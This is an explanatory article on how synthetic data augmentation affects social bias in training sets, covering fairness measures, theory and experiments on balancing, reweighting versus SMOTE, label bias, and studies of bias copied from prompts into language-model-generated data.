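# Synthetic Data Augmentation and Social Bias in Training Sets

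## Synthetic data, group skews and the measures of bias

Synthetic data augmentation means adding artificially generated examples to a real training set. The examples may be table rows, images, passages of text or sensor readings. Developers usually add them because the real data hold too few cases of something a model has to recognise. Many training sets describe people, and adding to them also changes how they represent women and men, ethnic groups, or the old and the young. The additions may carry over the social skews of the source data (the real data used to build or prompt the generator), make them worse, or reduce them. Studies disagree about which happens, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

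Most synthetic data augmentation is done because real data is scarce. Fraudulent payments typically make up less than 0.2% of transactions, according to *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024), a report by the Synthetic Data Expert Group, 21 specialists convened by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. A bank can add synthetic fraud cases to its few real ones before it trains a detector. Lenders have no repayment history for the applicants they rejected, so they have to infer whether those applicants would have repaid. The group warns about such inferences that "one cannot create information from nothing", and it prefers to use outside credit records where they exist.

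Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, give two further motives for using synthetic data in sensitive fields such as healthcare: strict privacy rules and the cost of labelling records by hand. Medical data also tend to under-represent minorities, often because of how clinical trials recruit. Susser, Schiff and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Health Data*, accept that synthetic records could in theory fill these gaps, but worry that researchers will generate synthetic patients from hard-to-reach communities instead of doing the slow work of recruiting real ones.

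### How generators make new examples

A generator is any procedure that produces synthetic examples. The simplest in common use is interpolation, which takes a record from the scarce class, finds one of its nearest neighbours, and places a new record at a random point on the line between them. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) is the standard version. Cormode, Maddock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Synthetic Tabular Data* that when several similar people appear in the data, the method produces near-duplicates of them.

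Statistical models estimate how often values occur together and draw new rows from those frequencies. To build a fake card payment, a program might draw an amount, say £2,000, then a type of merchant where people spend that much, then a channel such as online or in-store. A table with many columns has too many combinations of values to count, so graphical models keep only the strongest dependencies between columns. Copulas, which *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) lists among the statistical methods, reproduce the correlations between pairs of columns.

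A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. One turns random noise into examples, the other classifies examples as real or fake, and training adjusts the first until the second makes mistakes. The best-known failure is mode collapse, in which the output clusters around common kinds of cases. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) stress in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that minority cases can then be scarce or missing even when the overall quality scores look fine.

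A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that adds noise to real examples step by step. It can then generate new examples by starting from pure noise. *Generative Models for Synthetic Data* (2025) names the image generators DALL·E and Stable Diffusion as milestones, and there are also versions for tables. Diffusion models train more steadily than GANs, but how well they cover small groups still depends on the training data and the settings. For example, raising the guidance scale makes each example fit the requested category more closely but reduces variety within that category.

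Prompted language models need no training on the source data. The developer describes the task, pastes in some real records as text, and asks for more. Recasens and colleagues supplied between 20 and 100 example rows and requested two new ones per call. The output blends the patterns in those rows with what the model learned in its original training. This makes the method attractive when only a few dozen real records exist, but it also makes skews in the output hard to trace.

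### Four kinds of skew

Representation skew means that a group's share of the data differs from its share of the population of interest. Face datasets are a familiar case. *SynthFaces* (2026) reports running FairFace, a classifier that sorts faces into demographic categories, over existing collections and finding every one of them heavily tilted towards certain categories. (The paper's own term for this is "label bias", which more often refers to something else.)

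Outcome skew means that the favourable label is more common in one group than in another. Take a lender's record of 1,000 past applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Approved | Refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| B | 200 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Both | 1,000 | 440 | 560 | 44% |

If group B makes up a fifth of the lender's market, the table has no representation skew, but it still has a large outcome skew.

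Label bias occurs when the recorded labels are untrue or unjust. Suresh and Guttag, in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), give two examples of labels that stand in for something nobody measured. Arrests stand in for crime, and the pain medication a doctor prescribed stands in for the pain a patient felt. If doctors undertreat one group, its records understate its pain. In the loan table, some of the 160 refusals in group B may have gone to people who would have repaid, but the table contains no data that would show this.

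The fourth kind, unequal group fidelity, arises only when someone generates data. It means that synthetic examples match real ones more closely for some groups than for others. Susser and colleagues cite a finding of unequal fidelity in HealthGAN, a widely used generator of health records. *Synthia* (2025) measures group fidelity for personas, which are survey respondents invented by a language model, by computing the distance between synthetic and real opinions separately for each demographic group.

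Synthetic data tends to represent small groups less accurately because the generator has fewer records from which to estimate their patterns. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) describes less obvious causes. A group may be more varied than the others, or its attributes may depend on one another in ways too complex for the chosen model to represent. Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single person, may also affect groups differently depending on their size.

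The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. *FairSelect* (2026) describes artificial clinical datasets that each isolate one problem and are paired with a repair: SMOTE for rare combinations of subgroup and outcome, relabelling near the decision boundary for distorted labels, and standardisation for features that read differently in different groups. SMOTE would not fix distorted labels, because interpolating between two wrongly refused applicants produces another wrongly refused applicant.

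### Measuring the gap

The statistical parity difference is the favourable-outcome rate of the disadvantaged group minus that of the other group, so it is zero when the rates are equal. For the loan table it is 40/200 − 400/800 = 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. The disparate impact ratio is the first rate divided by the second, here 0.20/0.50 = 0.40, and it is one when the rates are equal. A disparity can look large by one measure and small by the other. Approval rates of 2% and 5% also have a ratio of 0.40, but their difference is only −0.03.

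A well-known threshold for this ratio is the "80% rule" advocated by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, under which a minority's selection rate should be at least 80% of the majority's (*Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems*, 2024). Applied by analogy to the lender, the rule would require at least 80 approvals in group B instead of 40.

Feldman and colleagues generalised the four-fifths rule for machine learning in *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), but noted that disparate impact is not in itself illegal, since an employer can plead business necessity. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to this use of the rule because a legal case needs a suitable comparison population, a proper statistical test and a causal link, and the ratio provides none of them. "Disparate impact" also has other meanings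 in work on synthetic data. Andrey and colleagues use it for synthetic data that lose more of their usefulness for some groups than for others. In the FCA Synthetic Data Expert Group's *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), it refers to whether synthetic data preserve the disparities in the real data.

Both measures consider only how often each group gets the good outcome. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object to this for two reasons. First, a lender could satisfy parity by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other at the same rate, which can easily happen when a model has seen little data on the second group. Second, when groups differ in how often they repay, parity rules out even a perfect predictor.

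Their alternative is that people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. The equal opportunity gap measures departure from this standard as the difference between groups in the share of actual positives that a model identifies. Suppose a downstream model (a model trained on the augmented data) is applied to new applicants with the same counts as the loan table. It approves 360 of the 400 applicants in group A whose recorded label is favourable, and 28 of the 40 in group B. The shares are 0.90 and 0.70, so the gap is 0.20.

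That calculation uses the loan table's record of past approvals as the label, but Hardt and colleagues had repayment in mind. A model that perfectly imitated a prejudiced loan officer would therefore have an equal opportunity gap of zero and a statistical parity difference of −0.30.

Total variation distance compares two whole distributions. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities for each value v, ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|, and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A generator might turn the loan table into 1,000 synthetic applicants, with 420 approved and 420 refused in group A, and 20 approved and 140 refused in group B. The proportion in each of the four group-label cells (all the examples that share one group and one label) is then off by 0.02, so the distance is 0.04, which looks like a close match.

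Yet group B has lost half its approved applicants. Its approval rate has fallen from 20% to 12.5%, and the statistical parity difference has widened to −0.375. The distance within each group is 0 for group A and 0.075 for group B. Bi and colleagues therefore recommend auditing quality scores group by group.

### Three comparisons

Claims that synthetic data "reproduce", "worsen" or "reduce" bias do not specify a baseline for the comparison. Three baselines are common, and a single paper may shift between them.

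| Comparison | Reproduce | Worsen | Reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data against source data | The difference stays at −0.30 | It widens, say to −0.375 | It narrows, say to −0.20 |
| Downstream model trained with synthetic data against one trained without | Both models show the same gap on the same real people | The model trained with synthetic data shows the wider gap | The model trained with synthetic data shows the narrower gap |
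| Data or model against an ideal of fairness | The distance from the ideal is unchanged | The distance grows | The distance shrinks |

When synthetic data is judged against its source, it succeeds by reproducing the source's bias. An auditor who cannot see a company's real records wants a synthetic copy that is exactly as unfair as the original. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) treats an average difference of less than 0.1 between fairness scores on the real and synthetic data as a good result, though an error of 0.1 would be a third of the gap in the loan table. By the same standard, a generator that narrows the gap is inaccurate, even though developers may want a narrower gap. The FCA group's 2025 report treats the choice to accept, reduce or deliberately add bias as one for the practitioner to document. Bias might be added, for example,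 to make rare events more frequent.

Comparing downstream models measures the effects of training on a dataset, which may not be predictable from the data alone. Recasens and colleagues therefore compute the statistical parity difference both in the synthetic rows and in a classifier's predictions for real people. The downstream result also applies only to the task tested. *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy* (2025) observes that synthetic rows that produce a fair model of loan decisions are not guaranteed to produce a fair model of income.

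An ideal of fairness has to come from outside the data. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contrasts two worldviews behind such ideals. In the first, the records describe people accurately, and differences between groups are a legitimate basis for unequal outcomes. In the second, the groups are equal in the qualities that matter, so a difference in the records points to bias in society or in the measurement. The −0.30 may therefore reflect real differences in creditworthiness under the first worldview, but is bias that should be corrected under the second, and improving the generator cannot settle which worldview is correct.

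A perfect copy of the real data can pass some measures of bias and fail others. Suppose a generator reproduces approval rates of 50% for group A and 20% for group B, along with every other pattern in the data. The total variation distance is zero, and neither group loses any fidelity. The copy passes the test that Andrey and colleagues propose, though they state that classifiers trained on data that pass may still be less accurate for some groups. It fails a test of equal approval rates, because the gap between the groups is still 0.30. If the loan officers wrongly refused people in group B, the copy also contains wrongly refused synthetic people in the same proportion.

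### Training on synthetic data, testing on real data

Most comparisons of downstream models use a procedure called "Train on Synthetic, Test on Real", which Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch named in *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017). The researcher splits the real data in two, trains a generator on one part, trains a classifier on the generator's labelled examples, and tests the classifier on the other part. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier trained on real data reached 99.1% accuracy and one trained on synthetic data reached 97.5%.

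Hyland and colleagues also tried the reverse, training on real digits and testing on synthetic ones, and got 98.8%. They trusted that figure less because it does not fall when a generator's output becomes less varied. A generator that produced only typical applicants, and hardly any approved ones from group B, could score very well on this test.

Training on synthetic data alone differs from augmentation, which keeps the real examples in the training set. *EMGFlow* (2026), a study of electrical signals from muscles, does not involve social groups but shows the difference. On one dataset, a classifier recognised hand gestures with 73.05% accuracy when trained on real signals, 68.91% when trained on synthetic signals, and 78.26% when trained on both. A fairness score from synthetic-only training may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of adding the same synthetic data to real data.

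The choice of test set matters as much. *Can Synthetic Data be Fair and Private?* (2025) tested every model on real data in one design and on the kind of data it was trained on in the other. In the second design, the test data varies with the model. If the generator has dropped the unusual members of group B, they are missing from the test data as well, so the test doesn't measure how the model performs on them.

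Testing on real data keeps the standard of comparison fixed but does not make it fair. The FCA group advises checking whether the real data are biased or incomplete, and *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (2026) cautions that a classifier's being fairer on the original test data does not establish that its decisions about actual people are fair. The same loan officers decided the cases of the lender's held-back applicants and those in the rest of the table, so when a model rejects someone they wrongly refused, the test counts the rejection as correct.

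## What theory predicts about copying and balancing data

A generator that has learned the source distribution exactly does not change the gap between groups, however many records it adds. A lender that adds 1,000 records from such a generator to the loan table can expect all four group-label cells to double, which leaves the statistical parity difference at −0.30.

The approval rate will vary a little from batch to batch by chance. With about 200 synthetic applicants in group B, roughly seven batches in ten will have a rate within three percentage points of 20%. A systematic change has to come from errors in the generator or from a decision to generate more of some kinds of record than others. Generator errors can build up if developers train each new generator on the last one's output.

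### Balancing the loan table

The usual decision is to balance the outcome. The table has 440 approvals and 560 refusals, so the lender adds 120 synthetic approvals. If these follow the group mix of the existing approvals, about 109 go to group A and 11 to group B. The approval rates rise to 56.0% and 24.2%, so the difference between them widens to −0.32, but the disparate impact ratio improves from 0.40 to 0.43. Researchers could therefore report that balancing increased or reduced bias, depending on which measure they used.

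The two measures disagree because the additions multiply the odds of approval (approvals divided by refusals) by the same factor in both groups, 560/440 or about 1.27. Group A's odds therefore remain four times group B's.

The same 120 approvals would close the gap if they all went to group B, which would then have 160 approvals and 160 refusals. Full balancing raises all four group-label cells to the size of the largest, 400. This also makes the groups equal in size, but 360 of the 400 approved applicants in group B are then synthetic, and the generator had only 40 real ones to learn from.

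| Records added | A approved | A refused | B approved | B refused | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 400 | 40 | 160 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1,000 from an exact copy | 800 | 800 | 80 | 320 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| 120 approvals in the existing mix | 509 | 400 | 51 | 160 | −0.32 | 0.43 |
| 120 approvals, all in group B | 400 | 400 | 160 | 160 | 0 | 1 |
| 600 records to fill every cell | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 | 1 |

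### How imbalance moves the decision boundary

Even if the training data has no gap between groups, a model's decisions may still have one. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) work out how the two gaps are related. They consider two groups, two labels, and a classifier that uses a person's features but not their group. Each of the four combinations of group and label has its own generator, and the developer chooses how many synthetic records to add to each. They judge the result by the equal opportunity gap in the real population.

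Imbalance shifts the decision boundary, which separates the cases a model accepts from those it rejects. One cause is a difference in base rates. If positives are rare in group B, negatives may outnumber them even among people with similar features, and the model then rejects all of those people.

Suppose positive examples are added to group B until its base rate matches group A's. For people with features x, this multiplies the odds of a positive label by 1 + (R − 1) × ω(x), where R is group A's overall odds divided by group B's, and ω(x) is group B's share of the original positives with those features. In the loan table, R is 4. The odds stay the same for features where all the approved applicants come from group A, and rise by a factor of 2.5 where half come from group B. In the second case, an applicant with a 30% chance of approval moves to 52% and crosses the decision boundary.

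The other cause is a difference in group size, which can create a gap even when the base rates are equal. Suppose that among applicants with short credit histories, 40% in group A and 70% in group B are good risks. If group A supplies 80% of these applicants, 46% of the combined pool are good risks and the model rejects them all. If the groups are equal in size, the share rises to 55% and the model accepts them all. Where members of group B are less likely to be good risks than members of group A with the same features, adding group B records shifts the model toward rejection instead.

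Neither kind of imbalance guarantees an equal opportunity gap. The theorems also require that group B be over-represented among the positives just below the boundary, and that enough positives lie there. Balancing must not leave group B with a higher true positive rate than group A. Cell counts are not enough to check these conditions. Checking them requires examining a narrow band of cases near the boundary, where a small group may have hardly any records.

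### The cost of generator error

For full balancing, Ma and colleagues prove a bound of this form:

reduction in the equal opportunity gap ≥ K × h − C × √ε

h adds up the contributions of unequal base rates, unequal group sizes and an unequal split between the labels. K depends on how many positives lie near the boundary and how over-represented group B is among them. The last term accounts for using synthetic records instead of real ones, and it contains the generator error ε. This error is the total variation distance between synthetic and real records in each cell, weighted by the share of the balanced dataset made up of synthetic records from that cell.

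In the fully balanced loan table, synthetic approvals in group B make up 22.5% of the records and synthetic refusals 15%. The error is therefore 0.225 times the distance in the approval cell plus 0.15 times the distance in the refusal cell. The penalty is proportional to the square root of the error, so cutting the error to a quarter halves the penalty.

In practice, the bound requires a very accurate generator. Under the paper's definition, C is at least 11.3, and the gap cannot shrink by more than its starting value. For a model with a gap of 0.20, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if ε is below about 0.0003. In the loan table, the generator would have to match both group B cells to within a total variation distance of about 0.0008, which nobody could achieve from 40 records. Balancing may still help at much larger errors, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

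The guarantee may not cover SMOTE. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to the line segments on which SMOTE's records lie, so the total variation distance can be as large as 1. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and present their SMOTE results as purely empirical.

Balancing can leave a gap between groups even with a perfect generator and unlimited data. Full balancing equalises the number of people in each cell but does not change their features. Suppose the balanced model approves everyone who earns more than £30,000. If 90% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 70% in group B earn that much, the equal opportunity gap is 0.20. More data only brings the trained model's gap closer to 0.20.

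Full balancing may also reduce accuracy. For a population in which all four cells are the same size, a model trained on the balanced data has an error rate at most 2ε above the best possible. But the lender's actual applicants are 80% group A, and a model trained on the raw data may be more accurate for them.

### When adding records makes a model worse

In an earlier paper, *Synthetic Augmentation in Imbalanced Learning*, two of the same researchers, Ma and Zhang (2026), studied imbalance between classes without considering social groups. They write the training objective as the ideal balanced objective plus two distortions. One comes from class imbalance and shrinks as synthetic records are added to the rare class, while the other comes from the generator's errors and grows with every synthetic record.

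Imbalance sometimes does no harm because both classes pull equally on the model at the balanced optimum. Adding synthetic records then only introduces the generator's errors. Ma and Zhang simulated such a case with 2,000 majority records and 100 minority records, using classes that were mirror images of each other. SMOTE did not improve the model, and usually made it worse as they added more records. The same happened with a generator that had the correct noise distribution and only had to estimate the centre of the minority class. Fresh draws from the true distribution did help, but that amounts to collecting more real data.

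When augmentation does help, equal class sizes may not be the best target. In one worked example, the minority class is centred one unit from the majority, but the generator places its records only half a unit away. The best number of synthetic records is then four times the number needed for balance. With balancing alone, the model never reaches the right answer, however much data it has. If the generator's error points in an unrelated direction, no number of synthetic records can cancel it.

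Ma and Zhang therefore recommend trying several amounts of synthetic data and keeping the one with the lowest balanced loss on held-out real data. On hospital records, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) often predicted deaths best with 40% to 60% of the synthetic records needed to balance the classes fully.

*Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) proposes estimating the generator's error in the majority class, where real data are plentiful, and using that estimate to correct the minority class. This works if the generator's error is similar in both classes. That assumption is risky for social groups, since generators tend to fit small groups less well.

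### Choosing where to add records

Because full balancing can add too much data in one cell and too little in another, Ma and colleagues propose a search method called Accuracy-Constrained Adaptive Synthetic Augmentation (ACASA). It starts with no synthetic records and tries changing the amount in one cell at a time. For each option, it trains the generators and the classifier on part of the real data, then measures the equal opportunity gap and the accuracy on the rest. It discards any option that lowers accuracy too much compared with no augmentation, picks the remaining option with the smallest gap, and repeats until no option brings a worthwhile improvement.

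They tested the method on simulated people with 15 features. The training data had 2,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group A, and 1,000 positives and 3,000 negatives in group B. They compared SMOTE with reweighting, which changes how much real records influence training instead of generating new ones. The figures are averages over 200 runs.

| Training data | Equal opportunity gap | Accuracy |
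|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.280 | 61.9% |
| Fully balanced by reweighting | 0.236 | 73.5% |
| Fully balanced by SMOTE | 0.214 | 75.6% |
| Adaptive reweighting | 0.167 | 73.1% |
| Adaptive SMOTE | 0.145 | 75.3% |

Switching from full balancing to the adaptive allocation reduced the gap by 0.069 with either technique, while switching from reweighting to SMOTE reduced it by 0.022 with either allocation. The choice of which cells to strengthen therefore mattered about three times as much as the use of synthetic records. The accuracy figures overstate the benefit of every form of balancing, because the test set had equal numbers from all four cells while two thirds of the training records were negatives.

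In another simulation, the researchers cut the number of positives in group B from 1,500 to 30. The gap under raw training grew at first, then shrank because the model had begun to miss positives in both groups. A small gap can therefore mean that the model performs poorly for both groups. Balancing gave erratic results when positives were scarcest, and the loan table's 40 approved applicants would fall in that part of the range.

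The search is also unreliable when a cell is that small. In the simulation, ACASA accepted a change if it reduced the estimated gap by more than 0.003. With 40 approved applicants in group B, changing the decision for one of them would move that group's estimated true positive rate by about 0.025, so the method could easily accept changes that only reflect noise.

The researchers' guarantee that ACASA finds a near-best allocation also depends on a strong assumption about how the gap varies with the amounts added. They show that the assumption fails for a perfect generator, because enlarging all four cells in proportion leaves the gap unchanged, and they offer a weaker guarantee that avoids the problem. The theory as a whole covers two groups, two labels and a stable population, so it does not address people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

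Ma and colleagues also used real records of US defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They used six features, such as age and prior offences, to predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and compared women with men over 100 random splits of the data. Full balancing reduced the equal opportunity gap whether they used reweighting, SMOTE or a diffusion model, and ACASA reduced it further.

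Predictive performance was less consistent. The researchers set separate decision thresholds for women and men to keep the gap below a chosen limit. With those thresholds, some of the fully balanced models predicted reoffending less well than models trained on the raw data, while the ACASA versions predicted it better. A positive prediction is also unfavorable to the person it concerns. Closing the gap means identifying reoffenders of both sexes at similar rates, but this doesn't show how it affects people wrongly flagged as likely reoffenders.

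### Synthetic records compared with reweighting

Instead of adding synthetic records to fully balance the loan table, a lender could reweight it, counting each approved applicant in group B ten times and each refused one 2.5 times. With a perfect generator and unlimited data, both methods give the model the same training objective. Synthetic records can therefore have an advantage over reweighting only when data is limited, because a generator might then produce ten plausible people instead of ten copies of one.

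Hassanat, Tarawneh and Altarawneh (2026), in *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid*, doubt that this advantage is large. They prove that adding synthetic records to a rare class has the same effect as giving the class more weight, plus a distortion that disappears only if the generator is exact. They then compare 91 oversampling methods, using three classifiers, with the best of three simple options: leaving the data alone, weighting the classes, or moving the decision threshold.

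The median gain in F1, a score that combines precision and recall, was below 0.01, and the predicted probabilities became less reliable in 77% to 93% of cases. Hassanat and colleagues argue that an ordinary classifier already succeeds where the classes are well separated. Where the classes overlap, many synthetic minority records land among majority cases. They call such records "invalid", but real minority records fail the same test about as often, so the label reflects class overlap more than the generator's quality.

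These results concern classes, so they do not directly contradict SMOTE's advantage of 0.022 in the equal opportunity gap. That advantage may arise because the simulation included extreme values in 4% to 12% of the records in each cell. Reweighting multiplies the influence of an outlier, while SMOTE averages it with its neighbours. But SMOTE also beat reweighting on the COMPAS data, so the simulated outliers are unlikely to be the full explanation.

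Balancing can also help when a model is too simple for its task. According to *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026), balancing does not change the ideal ranking of cases from least to most likely, but it can give such a model an easier target to approximate. Reweighting changes the target in the same way, so this benefit does not require synthetic records.

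The case for synthetic records is strongest when the generator was pretrained on outside data. A generator trained only on the lender's table has no independent information about group B. The diffusion model in the COMPAS experiment was trained on the same records as the classifier, and it performed about as well as SMOTE. A pretrained language model, by contrast, may have learned combinations of job, income and credit history that are common among creditworthy people in group B but that reweighting cannot supply because they are missing from the 40 approved records.

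However, the outside knowledge has to be true of the lender's own applicants. If it comes from another country or reflects a stereotype, it increases the generator error. In the experiments in *Synthetic Oversampling* (2024), adding records generated by a language model clearly beat adding nothing but fell short of training on all the original real data.

### Labels that balancing cannot correct

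All of this theory assumes that the recorded labels are correct. If 40 of the 160 refused applicants in group B would have repaid, full balancing with an accurate generator increases the number of refused applicants in that group from 160 to 400 and the number wrongly refused from 40 to 100.

The extra approvals may still offset some of the harm. If the wrongly refused people resemble the approved ones, 360 more approvals could outweigh the mistaken refusals, and the model would then approve people like those who were wrongly refused. But if the loan officers refused every self-employed person in group B, balancing has no approved examples of them to copy and only adds more refusals. There is also no reason to think 400 approvals is the right number, since that target comes from the size of the largest cell, not from how many people would have repaid.

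*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) similarly finds that training a model under an equal opportunity constraint can recover the right classifier when positives from the disadvantaged group are missing or mislabelled, but that the result depends on how the bias arose. Underrepresentation, which balancing addresses, may be a smaller problem than biased labels. In the experiments in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing some of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negatives harmed fairness considerably more than reducing the group's share of the training data.

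Label bias also undermines the choice of allocation. ACASA measures accuracy against the recorded labels, so its accuracy limit may rule out allocations that treat wrongly refused applicants better. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) points out that a drop in measured accuracy is not necessarily a problem when the labels encode discrimination. The COMPAS labels have a related weakness, because they include only reoffending that came to official attention.

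## Experiments that plant a known bias in language-model data

Some researchers plant a known bias in the records they put in a language model's prompt to find out whether a gap between groups in the synthetic data comes from those records or from the model's original training. They choose how skewed the records are, hold everything else fixed, and measure how skewed the output is. If the skew in the output changes with the skew in the records, the records caused the change.

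### Skewed examples in a prompt

Recasens and colleagues used this design for synthetic tables. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Granite-8B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-70B. They altered a fixed share of the example rows in each prompt and generated 5,000 synthetic rows for each setting.

They treat the output as a mixture of two sources:

output ≈ (1 − α) × prior + α × evidence from the prompt

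The prior is the data the model generates when given no examples, and α is the weight of the examples, between 0 and 1. Suppose 10% of the people a model generates without examples are Black, half the people in the examples are Black, and α is 0.75. If the model copies the examples' proportions accurately, 40% of the people in its output will be Black (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50%). Raising the share of Black people in the examples by ten percentage points would raise their share of the output by 7.5 points.

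Examples also make a prompt longer and change its format, which can alter the output even when the examples are not skewed. To allow for this, the researchers put rows that the model had generated without examples back into the prompt as examples, and used the output as their baseline. They measured how far the examples and the output each moved from this baseline and fitted a straight line, rather than estimating α itself. The slope of the line shows how strongly the output follows the examples.

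The first experiments varied only the share of examples that belonged to a group, such as Black people or women. In all four models, the group's share of the output rose roughly in proportion to its share of the examples, so even a mild skew had an effect. The rise was steeper in every model when there were more examples. Developers add examples to make synthetic data more like the real data, but this also makes the model copy the examples' skews more closely.

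Next, the researchers skewed the outcome in examples from Adult, a set of US census records labeled by whether income exceeds $50,000. They varied the share of high earners among the women in the examples and kept it at 50% among the men. They also told the model to generate equal numbers of women and men, so that group size could not affect the result. With Mixtral-8x7B, the share of high earners among synthetic women rose with the share in the examples, and more steeply with 80 examples than with 20. The share among synthetic men stayed near 50%.

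Qwen-70B followed the planted pattern most closely. Mistral-7B also changed the men's incomes, so it followed the pattern less closely than Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same family. The larger models were therefore better at copying a bias that affected only one group.

The models also copied patterns that appear only when two attributes are combined. The researchers made high incomes more common among Black women and White men, and less common among White women and Black men. Suppose the rates are 60% for the first two groups and 20% for the others, and all four groups are the same size. Then 40% of each sex and 40% of each race have high incomes, so comparing people by sex alone or race alone would show no gap. Granite-8B reproduced the planted pattern, and the differences between the four groups grew with the number of examples.

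In the main prompts, the researchers told the models to mirror the distributions in the examples, so the models were partly following instructions when they copied a skew. When the researchers removed that instruction and repeated the test on the COMPAS records, Mistral-7B and Granite-8B still copied the skew.

Classifiers trained on skewed synthetic rows were often skewed too. On COMPAS, altering 60% of the examples given to Mistral-7B widened the gap between a downstream classifier's predictions for African-American defendants and for others from 0.05 to 0.35. The classifier's F1 score barely changed, from 0.52 to 0.55, so someone who supplies part of a prompt could skew the data for one group on purpose without an accuracy check revealing it. On a set of bank marketing records, however, the classifier stayed close to its baseline even though the synthetic rows it was trained on, generated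 by Mixtral-8x7B, became much more skewed.

### Changing the prompt to reduce the gap

Recasens and colleagues also tested remedies that need no access to the model's internals. One added an instruction, which for COMPAS was to assign the positive label to all races equally often. Another removed examples one at a time until the gap between groups in the prompt was at most 0.02. The table shows the results when 30% of the 80 examples were skewed. The gap in the table is the absolute statistical parity difference in a downstream classifier's predictions for real people.

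| Data and generator | Gap, no remedy | Gap, instruction | Gap, examples removed | F1, no remedy | F1, instruction | F1, examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Granite-8B | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| COMPAS, Mixtral-8x7B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| COMPAS, Qwen-70B | 0.43 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Adult, Granite-8B | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
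| Adult, Mixtral-8x7B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Adult, Qwen-70B | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The instruction reduced the gap in four of the six cases and increased it in the other two. The largest reduction was with Qwen-70B on COMPAS, where the gap in the synthetic rows fell from 0.72 to 0.06. It is also the least convincing, because the classifier's F1 score fell to 0.39. A classifier that gave every defendant the same prediction would score about 0.35 and have no gap. Much of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the classifier barely distinguished between defendants.

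Removing examples reduced the gap in all six cases, usually with little loss in F1. With Qwen-70B on Adult, it nearly eliminated the statistical parity difference, but the equal opportunity gap rose from 0.09 to 0.36. On COMPAS, Qwen-70B's synthetic rows still had a gap of 0.61 even though the examples had almost none. The remaining gap must come from the model's prior or from other patterns in the examples, such as links between race and criminal record. Choosing different examples cannot remove the prior, which is one reason to modify the generator.

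### Training a model on its own text

Synthetic text can also be used to train the model that wrote it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "bias inheritance" to describe how such training passes on and strengthens biases. Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For the gender tests, the model wrote short biographies of architects, dentists, nurses, painters, professors and software engineers. The researchers mixed these with real biographies, half about men and half about women, and trained the model on the mixture. Synthetic text made up 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of it.

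One study used six types of prompt to introduce bias. Some asked for a biography of one person, and others described two colleagues and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one".

| Clue to identity | One person | Choice between two people |
|---|---|---|
| One stated trait | A female professor | A man and a woman who are both professors |
| Several stated traits | A 40-year-old man influenced by Portuguese culture | Two people of different ages, sexes and cultures |
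| A name | Someone called João | João and María, who work together |

A seventh, neutral prompt named only the profession. None of the prompts stated a stereotype, so any stereotype in the biographies came from the model. The experiment therefore controls the amount of synthetic text more precisely than the amount of bias. The training set stayed at 3,600 biographies, so each synthetic biography replaced a real one. Some of the effects may come from the loss of real data or from the style of synthetic text.

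In the first test, the model had to identify a person's profession from a real biography. Adding synthetic text to the training data raised accuracy for men and lowered it for women with every prompt the researchers used. Li and colleagues describe this as harm to the minority group. But the model was more accurate for women throughout, at roughly 84.5% to 87%, compared with 80% to 82% for men, so the change narrowed the accuracy gap.

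The salary test shows a clearer disadvantage for women. The researchers gave the model real biographies and asked it to recommend a salary for each person. Training on synthetic text raised the recommendations for both sexes, but generally more for men. Across all settings, the average recommendations ranged from about $115,000 to $135,000 for men and from $100,000 to $115,000 for women. The gap widened for every type of prompt except the one that offered a choice between two names.

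In the hiring test, the model had to choose one of eight names, a man's and a woman's from each of four cultures. The prompt described all the candidates as similarly qualified. Training on biographies meant to test gender bias made the model choose Spanish names more often, especially men's, and Arabic names less often.

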